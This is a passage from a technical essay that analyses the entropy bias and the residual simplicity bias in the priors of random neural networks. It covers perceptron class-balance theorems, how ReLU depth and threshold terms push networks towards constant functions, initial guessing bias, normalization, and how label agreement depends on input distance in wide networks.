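3. Let U be the set of inputs that belong to exactly one of X and S. To get from S to U, remove the inputs in both sets and add those in X alone. The total of U is therefore the total of S minus the neuron's sum.
4. So the neuron outputs 1 in row X exactly when U has a smaller total than S.
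5. As X runs through all 2^n sets, U also runs through all of them, once each. Hence t is the number of sets with a smaller total than S.
6. With probability 1, no two sets have the same total. If we list all sets in order of their totals, counting from 0, then t is the position of S in the list. Each position from 0 to 2^n − 1 belongs to exactly one S, and so to exactly one sign pattern.

With two inputs, one can check the result by hand. Suppose the first weight has magnitude 2 and the second has magnitude 1.

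| Sign of w₁ | Sign of w₂ | Total of positive weights | t | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | 0 | 0 | Constant 0 |
| − | + | 1 | 1 | Second input and not the first |
| + | − | 2 | 2 | Value of the first input |
| + | + | 3 | 3 | OR |

If the magnitudes are 1 and 2 instead, plus-minus gives t = 1 and minus-plus gives t = 2. In both cases, each value of t comes from exactly one of the four patterns, so its probability is 1/4.

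Step 6 requires weight magnitudes that almost never produce ties. If every weight is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the signs are still symmetric, but with two inputs, both sign patterns with one positive and one negative weight give t = 1, and no pattern gives t = 2.

Statisticians have used the same symmetry to build confidence intervals. *Sets of Typical Subsamples* (Atkins and Sherman, 1990) considers a random sample from a continuous variable symmetric about 0 and gives a group-theoretic condition under which a set of its subsamples provides "typical values" for 0. This means that 0 is equally likely to fall into any of the gaps between the ordered subsample averages, including the two outer ones. If the sample is the weights and the subsamples are all its non-empty subsets, t is the number of subsample averages above 0, so it is equally likely to take each of its possible values.

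### From equal classes to favored functions

Let F_t be the set of functions with t ones that the perceptron can express, and let |F_t| be their number. Together they have probability 2^-n, so their average probability is

2^-n / |F_t|.

The prior gives every class the same weight, so each function in a small class gets more probability than one in a large class. This is an entropy bias over individual functions.

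With seven inputs, the smallest classes are easy to count. The only function with no ones is the constant zero function. A function has exactly one 1 when a single weight is positive and it is smaller in magnitude than every other weight, so there are seven such functions. Larger classes can be counted as regions in the space of weights. Each row of the truth table divides that space into weights that give a positive sum and weights that give a negative sum. Together, the rows cut the space into regions, one for each expressible function.

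*Root Cones and the Resonance Arrangement* (Gutekunst, Mészáros and Petersen, 2019) lists the number of regions for up to eight weights. Seven weights give 347,326,352 regions. Mingard and colleagues had extrapolated a fairly close estimate of 3.97 × 10^8 from their ranking of sampled functions.

The same list gives the number of balanced functions. The sums for two opposite inputs, such as 1110000 and 0001111, add up to the total of all the weights. In a balanced function this total must be positive, and exactly one input in each opposite pair must give a 1. One can then lower the total to zero without changing any output except that of the all-ones input, which leaves one fewer free weight. So the balanced functions of seven inputs correspond to the regions for six weights, and there are 1,066,044 of them. For five inputs the count is 370, the same number that Mingard and colleagues found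 in 10^10 draws.

| Ones in the table (t) | Expressible functions of seven inputs | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 × 10^-3 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 × 10^-3 |
| 2 | 42 | 2 × 10^-4 |
| 3 | 126 | 6 × 10^-5 |
| 64 | 1,066,044 | 7 × 10^-9 |

The average probability per function falls by a factor of about a million between the constant function and the balanced ones, but a balanced expressible function is still about 2.5 times as likely, on average, as an expressible function in general. This is because the balanced class is smaller than the average class, which has about 2.7 million members. Mingard and colleagues expected the middle classes to be much larger than the extreme ones. The balanced class is much larger than the extremes, but its size is limited because a balanced function must give opposite inputs different outputs.

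Entropy also fails to rank individual functions by probability. The strictest version of simplicity bias, as formulated in the forum post *a brief note on simplicity bias*, says that a less complex function is always more probable than a more complex one. The perceptron breaks this rule when complexity is measured by entropy. In samples with Gaussian weights, the most probable functions with 64 ones came up more often than the most probable functions with 47.

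The theorem proves that a bias exists, which the compression argument behind the simplicity bound cannot do. Functions with class balance 0, 1 or 127 account for 3/128 of all draws, about 2.3 percent, and each has a formula with fewer than 14 connectives. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the chance of drawing one with such a short formula would be far below one in a million. More generally, Mingard and colleagues show that the perceptron has a more than k/896 chance of computing a function that needs fewer than k connectives.

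*Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) reproduces a later summary of the theorem, which describes a bias towards "certain simple functions". The word "certain" matters because the perceptron never computes some simple functions, such as the majority vote or the AND of all seven inputs, whose truth table has a single 1. Both functions output 0 whenever exactly one input is 1. To match this, the perceptron could have no positive weights, so it would output 0 everywhere.

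### Magnitudes decide which function

The proof also shows that any residual bias must come from the magnitudes. For any magnitudes, t is uniformly distributed, and once t is known, the magnitudes alone determine the sign pattern and therefore the function. So changing the distribution of the magnitudes cannot alter the entropy bias, but it can completely change the residual bias.

Two extreme distributions of the magnitudes, both covered by the theorem, show this. If the magnitudes are so spread out that each weight outweighs all the smaller ones combined, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every balanced function the neuron computes copies a single input. If the magnitudes are nearly equal, no weight can outweigh the other six combined, and the neuron never copies an input.

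Gaussian and uniform weights lie between these extremes. Mingard and colleagues took 10^8 draws from each distribution, sorted the resulting functions into classes by t, and plotted probability against LZ complexity for t = 9, 16, 41 and 64. By the theorem, each class should receive about 781,000 draws.

In the Gaussian samples, probability varied widely among functions with the same t, and simpler functions tended to be more probable. This tendency was clearest in the more balanced classes. The range of LZ complexity also grew as t approached 64, where the single-input functions had unusually high probabilities.

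The classes with t = 16 and t = 64 had a wider range than those with t = 9 and t = 41. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to repeating tables, which are possible only when t is compatible with the table's length. Their example for t = 16, the pattern 0001 repeated, has 32 ones, and a perceptron without a threshold term cannot compute it. A suitable example is the function "the last input is 1 and the two before it are 0", whose table is 01000000 repeated 16 times and therefore contains 16 ones.

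Chance cannot explain the spread at t = 64. If all 1,066,044 expressible balanced functions were equally likely, each would appear 0.73 times on average, and the probability that even one appeared ten or more times would be below 1 percent. With uniform weights, a function that copies a single input is expected to appear about 155 times.

The evidence for a link with LZ complexity is less precise. It consists of scatter plots that exclude functions seen only once or twice. This removes most of the balanced class, because a function had to appear at about four times the average rate to be included. The plots therefore show only the most probable balanced functions and provide little evidence about typical ones.

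Uniform weights weakened the relation slightly. The single-input functions at t = 64 stood out less than with Gaussian weights, although plots of probability against rank looked almost the same for the two distributions. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the entropy bias, which is identical in both cases, mainly determines the ranking.

### The probability of copying one input

For uniform weights, the probability that the perceptron copies its last input is 2^-n/n!. The weights have the required signs with probability 2^-n, and a short integral shows that the last weight exceeds the combined magnitude of the others with probability 1/n!.

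Suppose the magnitudes are uniform between 0 and 1 and the last one equals x. The other n − 1 magnitudes add up to less than x with probability x^(n−1)/(n−1)!, which is the volume of the corner that this condition cuts from a cube. Averaging over x gives

∫₀¹ x^(n−1)/(n−1)! dx = 1/n!.

The class average is 2^-n/|F_t|, so a single-input function is |F_t|/n! times as likely as the average. For five inputs, the factor is 370/120, or 3.08.

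One weight is more likely to dominate when weights are Gaussian than when they are uniform, because a Gaussian occasionally produces a value far larger than the rest, while uniform weights are bounded. Geometry gives the exact probability for three and four inputs. With three inputs, the last weight is larger in magnitude than the other two combined with probability 0.216, compared with 1/6 for uniform weights. With four inputs, it is larger than the other three combined with probability 1/12, compared with 1/24.

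| Inputs | Expressible balanced functions | Single-input function relative to class average, uniform weights | The same, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 32 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 370 | 3.08 | about 10 |
| 6 | 11,292 | 15.7 | – |
| 7 | 1,066,044 | 212 | – |

Mingard and colleagues obtained the ratio of about 10 by simulation, and the other ratios are calculated from the formulas and the published counts. Within this class, a perceptron with three inputs and uniform weights has no residual bias, but one with a few more inputs can have a large bias. The figure of 3.08 therefore gives little idea of the effect in the seven-input systems that most of the experiments use.

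These ratios average only over functions the neuron can express. Most of the departure from an entropy-only prior comes from the limit on which functions those are. With five inputs, the neuron can compute only 370 of the roughly 3 × 10^8 balanced functions that return 0 on the all-zero input. These 370 are far from a random selection, because a hyperplane must separate the inputs mapped to 1 from those mapped to 0. A network with a hidden layer doesn't necessarily have that restriction.

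### Equal LZ complexity and unequal probability

The perceptron also shows that a preference for low LZ complexity cannot replace the entropy bias as an explanation. For example, one function of seven inputs returns the value of the first input, and another returns 1 only when the first input is 1 and the other six are 0. Both truth tables split into three pieces whether read forwards or backwards, so both functions have an LZ complexity of 21.

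With uniform weights, the function with a single 1 has probability 2^-7/7, or 1/896, so it is 720 times as likely as the single-input function. LZ complexity explains none of this difference, and formula length would predict the reverse, since the single-input function needs no connectives and the function with a single 1 needs six.

Gaussian weights narrow the gap by making the single-input function more likely while leaving the other function's probability unchanged. In the extreme case where each weight is larger in magnitude than all the smaller ones combined, the gap disappears, and both functions have probability 1/896. Functions with the same class balance have a lower average probability when there are more of them, but a favored function in a large class can make up much of the difference.

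### A perceptron that computes only balanced functions

Centering the inputs, by coding them as −1 and 1, removes class balance from the comparison. Flipping every input then reverses the sign of the neuron's sum, so exactly one of each pair of opposite input vectors gives a 1. Every function the perceptron computes is therefore balanced and has an entropy of 1.

Mingard and colleagues tested such a perceptron with Gaussian weights. With five inputs, there are few enough functions to find them all. Gutekunst and colleagues count 1,882, compared with 11,292 for inputs coded as 0 and 1. The functions still had clearly unequal probabilities, and in a second plot, probability again tended to fall as LZ complexity rose. A preference for lopsided outputs cannot have produced this pattern, because none of the functions had them.

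With three inputs, a perceptron copies or negates one input if that input's weight is larger in magnitude than the other two combined. Otherwise it computes a majority vote, possibly with some inputs negated. There are six single-input functions and eight majority votes. With uniform weights, each kind accounts for half of all draws, so each single-input function has probability 1/12 and each majority vote 1/16. With Gaussian weights, the probability of each single-input function rises to about 0.108 and that of each majority vote falls to about 0.044, so a given single-input function is about 2.5 times as likely as a given majority vote.

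The preference grows with the number of inputs. With five inputs and uniform weights, a function that copies or negates a single input has probability 1/240, almost eight times the average for all 1,882 functions. The simulations with Gaussian weights imply roughly 25 times the average.

This is the cleanest evidence from the perceptron that probability can vary with structure at fixed class balance, but it covers a very restricted set of functions. On three centered inputs, the perceptron can compute 14 of the 70 balanced functions, and the other 56, including parity, have probability zero. Mingard and colleagues regard the complete absence of an entropy bias here as a peculiarity of centered inputs without a threshold term, and the bias returns when they add threshold terms or hidden layers.

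### Counting the inequalities

Mingard and colleagues offer an explanation, based on regions of weight space, for why simpler functions would be more probable within a class. A function's region consists of all weights that satisfy a certain list of inequalities, such as "the third weight is positive" or "the first two weights add up to less than zero". If a function needs more inequalities, or more complicated ones, its region should tend to be smaller. Simple procedures convert the list to the function and back, so the two should have about the same Kolmogorov complexity.

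They divide the inequalities into three types: those that fix the sign of a weight, those that compare the magnitudes of two weights, and those that involve more than two weights. They conjecture that, with Gaussian weights, functions with more inequalities of the last type have lower probability. They worked out the inequalities for small values of t, found that the range in their number and complexity seemed to grow with t, and proved that for every n some function needs n − 2 of them. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a proof of simplicity bias.

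The total number of inequalities cannot explain much of the difference in probability between functions. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) studies the same regions for neurons with a threshold term. It shows that the number of inequalities equals the smallest number of labeled examples that single out a function from all others the neuron can compute. With n inputs, this number is at least n + 1 and averages at most 2n. For seven inputs, the minimum is 8 and the average is at most 14, while the probabilities of individual functions differ by many orders of magnitude.

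Without a threshold term, the minimum is n. Several functions of seven inputs reach it and still have very different probabilities:

| Function | t | Inequalities | Inequalities with more than two weights | Probability, uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given input is 1 and the other six are 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1/896 |
| At least one of two given inputs is 1 and the other five are 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1/5,376 |
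| One given input is 1, two others are not both 1, and the last four are 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1/26,880 |
| Value of a single input | 64 | 7 | 1 | 1/645,120 |

The two functions with t = 3 test the conjecture directly because they have the same class balance. The one with five complicated inequalities is five times as likely as the one with only one, the reverse of what we would expect from the conjecture. Mingard and colleagues simplify their count by fixing the order of the magnitudes first. Each function then needs one complicated inequality, so by this count, they should be equally likely.

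Symmetry explains the factor of five. The more probable function is symmetric in two of its inputs and in the other five, so it is compatible with 240 of the 5,040 orders of the magnitudes, while the other function is compatible with only 48. Mingard and colleagues also discuss this effect. If a function does not change when certain inputs are swapped, its inequalities cannot require one of those inputs' weights to be larger than another. Symmetric functions are often simple, so this could produce part of the link with LZ complexity.

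Symmetry is not the whole explanation either. On three centered inputs, the majority vote treats all inputs alike and is defined by three inequalities on the weights. A single-input function treats one input differently and needs four inequalities, yet it is more probable, especially with Gaussian weights. A function's probability is the share of the weight distribution that falls inside the region its inequalities define, and neither the number of boundaries nor the symmetry of that region determines this share.

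### The fixed-subset identities

Mingard and colleagues also derive exact results for parts of the truth table. If all but m inputs are fixed at 0, the weights of the fixed inputs have no effect, so the perceptron behaves like a smaller one with m inputs and the theorem applies again. The number of ones in the corresponding 2^m rows of the truth table is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2^m − 1.

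They write that these identities "imply a strong bias within each" class of functions with the same t, but caution that an entropy-only prior gives almost the same values. The agreement becomes exact if that prior is restricted to functions that output 0 on the all-zero input, as the perceptron always does. Suppose the number of ones among the outputs in the other 127 rows is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 127, with all arrangements equally likely. A given input is 0 in 64 rows. One of them is the all-zero row, and the number of ones among the outputs in the other 63 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 63. The probability that all 64 outputs are 0 is therefore exactly 1/64, as for the perceptron, instead of the 1/65 that results if the all-zero input may give a 1.

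The same reasoning applies to every choice of fixed inputs, so the identities are not evidence of a residual bias. With two inputs, the entropy-only prior and the perceptron both satisfy all of them, even though the entropy-only prior gives XOR a probability of 1/12 and the perceptron never computes it.

The two priors assign different probabilities to the outputs on other groups of rows, such as the seven inputs that contain a single 1. The perceptron's output on each of these inputs depends only on the sign of one weight, so the seven outputs behave like independent coin tosses, and all of them are 0 with probability 1/128. Under the entropy-only prior, the number of ones among the seven is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, so the probability is 1/8. If all seven outputs are 0, every weight of the perceptron is negative, and its output must be 0 on the remaining 120 rows. The entropy-only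 prior would still give each of those rows a 1/9 probability of having output 1.

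## Depth and threshold terms: how networks are pushed towards constant functions

A perceptron without a threshold term is equally likely to produce each class balance it can reach. Adding ReLU layers or large threshold terms shifts probability towards the constant functions, and in the limit all of it is on the two constants. This is the best evidence for the objection that network priors favor only near-constant functions, because a prior almost entirely on constants gives very little probability to structured functions of any kind.

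### What a ReLU layer does to a pair of inputs

Mingard and colleagues prove that average entropy falls as ReLU layers are added to a network with infinitely wide hidden layers. In that limit, the sum reaching the output neuron is Gaussian over random draws of the weights. If the sums for two inputs have correlation ρ, the two outputs differ with probability arccos(ρ)/π, which falls from one half at ρ = 0 to zero at ρ = 1.

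A ReLU layer raises the correlation because its outputs are never negative, so they have a positive average for every input. Suppose two inputs produce uncorrelated sums at the hidden neurons, each with mean 0 and variance 1. After the ReLU, each has an average of 0.399, so the average of their product is 0.399², or 0.159. The average square of either one is 0.5. Because the next layer's weights have mean zero, the correlation between its sums is 0.159/0.5, or 0.318 (exactly 1/π).

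Without threshold terms, the general rule for one more layer is

ρ_new = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π, with θ = arccos(ρ).

The result is always larger than ρ, unless ρ is already 1. Applying the rule repeatedly to a pair that starts out uncorrelated, such as 1110000 and 0001111, gives these values:

| Hidden ReLU layers | Correlation | Probability that the outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
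| 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

The outputs approach perfect agreement slowly. In very deep networks, the probability that they differ is roughly 3 divided by the number of layers, so it is still about 3 percent with 100 layers.

### From correlation to entropy

If these were the only two inputs, the entropy would be 1 when the outputs differ and 0 when they agree. The last column of the table would then be the average entropy, which falls from 0.50 to 0.19. For a larger set of m inputs, the argument takes three steps:

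1. If the correlations between inputs rise, so does the probability that all the inputs in any given group have output 1.
2. The average of t^k is a sum of such probabilities, so it rises for every k above 1. The average of t itself stays at m/2, because each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So t spreads out towards its extremes.
3. Entropy is a concave function of t, highest in the middle and lowest at the ends. With p = t/m and a distribution symmetric around one half, its average is (1 − 2 Σ ⟨p^k⟩ / (k(k − 1))) / ln 2, where the sum runs over k = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and ⟨p^k⟩ is the average of p^k. Every term in the sum rises, so the average entropy falls.

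The last lemma in the published proof omits the minus signs from the definition of entropy, which leads to the conclusion that average entropy rises. With the signs restored, the lemma supports the theorem as stated.

The theorem applies to any set of inputs. Without threshold terms, each extra layer lowers the average entropy as long as some pair of inputs is not perfectly correlated. With threshold terms, Mingard and colleagues prove the same for every layer if the variance of those terms is above 1. For smaller variances, they prove it only once the network has enough layers.

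The exception arises because inputs can differ in length. If one input is twice another, a neuron without a threshold term computes sums z and 2z, which always have the same sign. With a threshold term, the sums are b + z and b + 2z, which can have opposite signs, so the correlation can fall. In the proof, this can happen only when the two inputs' sums have different variances. Centered Boolean inputs all have the same length, so their sums have equal variance and the correlation never falls.

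The theorem covers only the total probability of each class balance t, not how a network divides that probability among functions with the same t.

### Seven inputs and up to eight hidden layers

Mingard and colleagues also measured the distribution of t for networks with seven inputs and up to eight hidden layers. They gave each hidden layer 64 neurons, so that the networks could compute every Boolean function. With inputs coded as 0 and 1, the flat distribution of the perceptron bent upwards at both ends and stayed fairly flat in the middle. As they added layers, the probability of t = 0 approached one half. By symmetry, the other half goes to the opposite constant. (Without threshold terms, the all-zero input always gives 0, so strictly the opposite function has 127 ones.)

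A hidden layer also strengthens the entropy bias over individual functions by making every balanced function expressible, whereas a network without one can express only about a million of them. Even if every class balance kept its probability of about 1/128, the average probability of a balanced function would fall from about 7 × 10^-9 to about 3 × 10^-40, while that of the constant function would stay at about 1/128.

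With centered inputs, the perceptron computes only balanced functions, the opposite extreme from constant ones. But adding depth changes this. Opposite inputs have a correlation of −1, which the rule above maps to 0, so a single wide ReLU layer makes their outputs independent, and later layers make them increasingly likely to agree. In the measurements, centered networks quickly came to resemble uncentered ones as layers were added.

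Depth has this effect only with certain nonlinearities. Mingard and colleagues prove that adding linear layers to the perceptron does not change the distribution of t. In networks with the S-shaped tanh function, depth can have this effect or the opposite one. With large weights and no threshold terms, these networks enter the chaotic regime, where most pairs of inputs become less correlated as depth increases. Such a network can compute only odd functions, which give opposite outputs to opposite inputs and are therefore balanced. With enough depth, all odd functions become equally likely, which removes both the entropy bias and any residual bias among the odd functions.

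### Larger threshold terms

Adding a very small threshold term b slightly weakens the preference for constants. It changes the output only for the all-zero input, where the weights contribute nothing and the sign of b decides the output. Half of the networks that computed the constant 0 without b now output 1 for that input. For a perceptron with seven inputs, each constant function then has probability 1/256, while every other possible number of 1s in the truth table has probability 1/128.

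Larger threshold terms have the opposite effect, because a large positive b maps every input to 1 and a large negative b maps every input to 0. Mingard and colleagues drew the weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and increased the standard deviation of b. The probability of each constant function rose well above 1/128 and approached one half. By direct calculation, it is about 0.39 when the standard deviation of b is 10. Mingard and colleagues found the same limit in networks with hidden layers.

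In deep ReLU networks, even modest threshold terms can greatly speed up the effect of depth. In *When Bias Meets Trainability*, Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2025) followed the correlation through 100 layers of 10,000 neurons, with a threshold variance of 0.1. The correlation approached 1 at every weight variance they tried, and did so exponentially when the weight variance times the layer width was below 2. When this product is 1, for example, the gap between the correlation and 1 eventually halves with each layer. The signal from the input shrinks at each layer, while the layer adds a new threshold term that is the same for every input.

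### Image classifiers and initial guessing bias

Mingard and colleagues also found a bias towards low entropy when the inputs were images instead of Boolean. They took a convolutional network with four layers, ReLU activations and a single Boolean output, and drew its weights 10^5 times. For each draw, they counted how many images received a 1 in a fixed random sample of 100 from either MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR10. They concluded that the bias is probably a generic property of ReLU networks.

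The CIFAR10 test used both raw pixel values between 0 and 1 and images centered by subtracting each pixel's average. The results were plotted, but the difference between them was not quantified. Later theory predicts the direction of this difference, since inputs far from zero should strengthen the preference for one class.

That theory comes from *Initial Guessing Bias* by Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), who studied how an untrained classifier divides a dataset between classes. In one test, they passed CIFAR10 photographs of dogs and cats through small untrained convolutional networks. Networks with tanh and average pooling usually classified about half of the images as dogs. Networks with ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group of neurons, most often classified all of them as dogs or none of them. These networks favor neither class when averaged over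 many random initializations, but most individual networks strongly favor one.

The positive average output of ReLU neurons over the dataset pushes networks towards constant functions and also raises correlations. The next layer multiplies these averages by random weights, so each output neuron's values cluster around a random center that may be far from zero. If the two output neurons' centers are far apart compared with the spread of values around them, the same neuron has the larger output for nearly every image.

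Francazi and colleagues measure this with a ratio γ, the variance of the centers over random weights divided by the variance of the outputs over the data. The fraction of inputs assigned to the first class is then

G = Φ(√γ × z),

where z is a standard Gaussian number that depends on the weights and Φ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. When γ is small, G stays close to one half. When γ = 1, every value of G is equally likely, and when γ is large, G is nearly always close to 0 or 1.

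Bassi and colleagues prove that, for uncorrelated inputs of equal length, the correlation in a wide network equals γ/(1 + γ). The correlations in the table therefore correspond to γ = 0.47 for one hidden layer, 0.98 for two and 5.0 for eight. Fewer than 0.1 percent of random networks with one hidden layer would give the same answer to at least 99 percent of inputs, compared with about 2 percent of those with two layers and about 30 percent of those with eight.

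The preference appears only when the hidden neurons' average output over the data is not zero. The average is zero for tanh with centered inputs and for a ReLU shifted down by the right amount, but not for an ordinary ReLU. Shifting the inputs far from zero, or taking the maximum over ever larger groups of neurons, makes γ grow without limit even with one hidden layer. Adding layers also makes γ grow without limit, but only if the preference already exists. The same effect appeared in residual networks and vision transformers, and real images strengthened it because they are correlated with one another.

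These results support the claim that untrained networks favor lopsided outputs, but they can't show that networks favor nothing else. The theory assumes random inputs in which every pair is equally unrelated, so all rearrangements of the outputs are equally likely and the network is an entropy-only prior by construction. With two hidden layers, the network comes close to the equal-weight version of this prior. The theory doesn't account for real inputs, such as the rows of a truth table, resembling each other to different degrees.

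### Normalization layers

Many modern networks rescale the signals between layers. Batch normalization subtracts each neuron's average over a batch of inputs from its signal, then divides by the neuron's standard deviation over that batch. Layer normalization does the same for each input, using the average and standard deviation over all neurons in the layer. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025) shows how each method affects the initial preference for one class in fully connected ReLU networks.

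| Normalization | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Weak preference that does not grow with depth | Balanced predictions |
| Layer | Preference grows with depth | Balanced predictions |

Batch normalization before the ReLU removes each neuron's random center, but the ReLU then creates a new positive average. The preference therefore stays at about the level of a network with one hidden layer. Layer normalization averages over neurons instead. Their random centers cancel out in that average, so subtracting it doesn't remove them, and they accumulate from layer to layer. The predictions closely matched simulations on random inputs and CIFAR10. On MNIST, where many pixels have similar values in every image, the simulations deviated more from the predictions, but normalization before the ReLU still gave the stronger preference.

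### How quickly training removes the preference

A network must lose any strong preference for one class before it can do well on balanced data. If it assigns every image to one of ten equally common classes, its accuracy is 10 percent. More generally, Francazi and colleagues show that the error rate is at least the most-predicted class's share of the predictions minus its true share of the data.

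Standard training can remove the initial preference for one class early on. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, trained ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Before training, the network gave one class an average probability close to 1. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each class's average probability converged to about 0.1 within the first pass through the data, or about 1,560 updates. Accuracy on the classes that started with low probabilities took longer to improve.

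The strong initial preference in this experiment is surprising because ResNets normally apply batch normalization before the ReLU, which should leave only a weak preference. One possible reason is that the theorem covers plain fully connected networks, while ResNets also have shortcut connections that skip layers. Another is that batch normalization usually relies on stored averages during evaluation, and an untrained network has not collected any yet.

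How quickly the preference disappears also depends on the loss and on how strong the preference is. Pellegrino and colleagues tried a loss that ignores every example whose correct class has a probability below 0.1. The probabilities again converged at first, but then the favored class became dominant and stayed so for the rest of the 20 passes. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi varied γ by shifting the input data and found that stronger preferences took longer to disappear. Training became dramatically slower when the preference was strong.

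A network whose prior is dominated by constant functions can still learn other functions well. Bassi and colleagues show that, in a broad class of wide networks, the weight variances that let signals and gradients pass best through many layers also produce a strong initial preference for one class. In their experiments, such networks lost this preference early in training.

### The puzzle of batch normalization

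Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work by Kyle Luther and Sebastian Seung, and by David Page, indicating that batch normalization makes ReLU networks less likely to compute a constant function. Yet batch normalization often improves generalization on datasets whose classes are equally common. If a preference for near-constant functions were the main reason networks generalize, weakening it should make generalization worse.

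Mingard and colleagues suggest that batch normalization may help because it gives more probability to high-entropy functions, which suit balanced data better. They have preliminary evidence that matching the prior to the task matters. They trained small networks to tell one class of handwritten characters from all the others, and shifted the output neuron's threshold term so that the untrained networks output more or fewer ones. Shifts towards the more common label tended to raise test accuracy. Accuracy peaked near the true class balance for a fully connected network on MNIST, but the other combinations of network and dataset showed no such peak.

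Reducing the prior weight on constant functions cannot by itself explain the improvement, at least for a learner that starts from the prior and discards every function that disagrees with the data. Once this learner has seen one example of each class, it has discarded both constant functions, so their prior weight, whether high or low, no longer affects its predictions. Batch normalization could then improve those predictions only by changing the relative probabilities of the remaining functions.

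It could also help by making training easier. Francazi and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-9, a smaller network, on CIFAR-10, one with batch normalization before the ReLU and one with it after. The second version had a lower γ, lost its initial preference sooner and learned faster. The two versions also differed in test performance, even where their training curves later overlapped. Moving the normalization changed both the prior and the speed of training, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

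The puzzle is therefore evidence against the idea that networks generalize because they favor constant functions, but it is not evidence that they favor structured ones. The experiments with normalization measured class shares and accuracy, which do not show whether the prior favors some functions over others with the same class balance.

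## Wide networks: separating the constant part from the rest

Class shares show only how many inputs receive a 1, not which ones, so detecting a residual bias requires comparing outputs on pairs of inputs. Under an entropy-only prior, the probability that two inputs share a label does not depend on the distance between them. If nearby inputs share a label more often than distant ones, the prior has a residual bias. We can calculate the size of this bias for very wide networks.

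### How often two inputs share a label

In an infinitely wide network, the correlation r between the output neuron's sums for two inputs determines how often their labels differ, as in the previous section. The rule has a geometric explanation. Only the signs of the sums matter, so we can rescale both to variance 1. They then behave like the projections of a randomly pointing arrow onto two fixed directions separated by an angle of arccos(r). The projections have opposite signs when the line perpendicular to the arrow falls between the two directions, which happens with probability arccos(r)/π. Therefore

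P(same label) = 1 − arccos(r)/π.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, give the recursion for r when the inputs are centered. Without threshold terms, two inputs that differ in h of n bits start with correlation 1 − 2h/n, and each hidden layer applies the ReLU rule from the previous section once. For one hidden layer and two seven-bit inputs that differ in one bit, the calculation is:

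1. The starting correlation is 5/7, or 0.714, which is an angle of 0.775 radians.
2. The ReLU rule gives r = (0.700 + 2.366 × 0.714)/π = 0.761.
3. The angle is now 0.706 radians, so the inputs share a label with probability 1 − 0.706/π, or 0.775.

The other distances work the same way:

| Differing bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of sharing a label | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.629 | 0.580 | 0.543 | 0.515 | 0.500 |

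The average over all pairs is 0.612. It depends only on how often each class balance occurs, so an entropy-only prior with the same distribution of t would give 0.612 at every distance. The network therefore has a residual bias towards functions that treat similar inputs alike.

This network cannot compute every function. With centered inputs, one hidden layer and no threshold terms, the difference between its sums for opposite inputs is always linear, which rules out parity, for example. A second hidden layer removes this restriction. In the infinitely wide limit, each of the 2^128 functions then has a positive probability, and closer inputs still get the same output more often, because under the ReLU rule a higher correlation at one layer always produces a higher correlation at the next.

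### What depth does to the dependence on distance

Mingard and colleagues proved that extra ReLU layers lower the average entropy, but that leaves open whether they also weaken the residual bias. Repeating the calculation for deeper networks shows that they do:

| Hidden layers | Agreement at distance 1 | At distance 3 | At distance 7 | Average over all pairs | Disagreement at distance 1, relative to average |
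|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Some flattening is inevitable when all pairs agree more often. To correct for this, the last column shows the probability that one-bit neighbors disagree, divided by the average disagreement probability over all pairs. An entropy-only prior would give exactly 1. The ratio rises with depth from 0.58 to 0.80, so deeper networks are closer to an entropy-only prior even after accounting for their stronger preference for constant functions.

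Without threshold terms, the ratio approaches 1 as depth increases. Once the angle θ between two inputs is small, a ReLU layer reduces it to about θ − θ²/(3π), so 3π/θ grows by about 1 per layer. After L layers, the outputs for the two inputs disagree with probability roughly 3/(L + c), where c is large for pairs that started close together. As L grows, c matters less, so the differences between pairs fade and the prior approaches an entropy-only one, which means the critics are right about extremely deep networks of this kind.

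The depth that counts as extreme grows with the number of inputs. For one-bit neighbors, c is about 4.7√n. Halving the probability that such neighbors disagree takes about 11 layers with seven inputs, but about 130 with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. In a ten-layer network with 784 binary inputs, one-bit neighbors disagree about 2 percent of the time, and typical pairs about 16 percent. Experiments with seven inputs and many layers therefore exaggerate how much depth weakens the residual bias in networks with more inputs.

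Threshold terms can also preserve the dependence on distance. As described above, they make correlations approach 1 exponentially fast when the weight variance times the layer width is below 2. Eventually each layer shrinks the gap between r and 1 by the same factor for every pair, so the gaps keep their relative sizes. For example, with seven-bit inputs, a weight variance times width of 1, and a threshold variance of 1, one-bit neighbors end up disagreeing about half as often as opposite inputs, however many layers follow. Nearly all such networks compute a constant, but the exceptions still tend to give neighbors the same label.

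### The Fourier expansion

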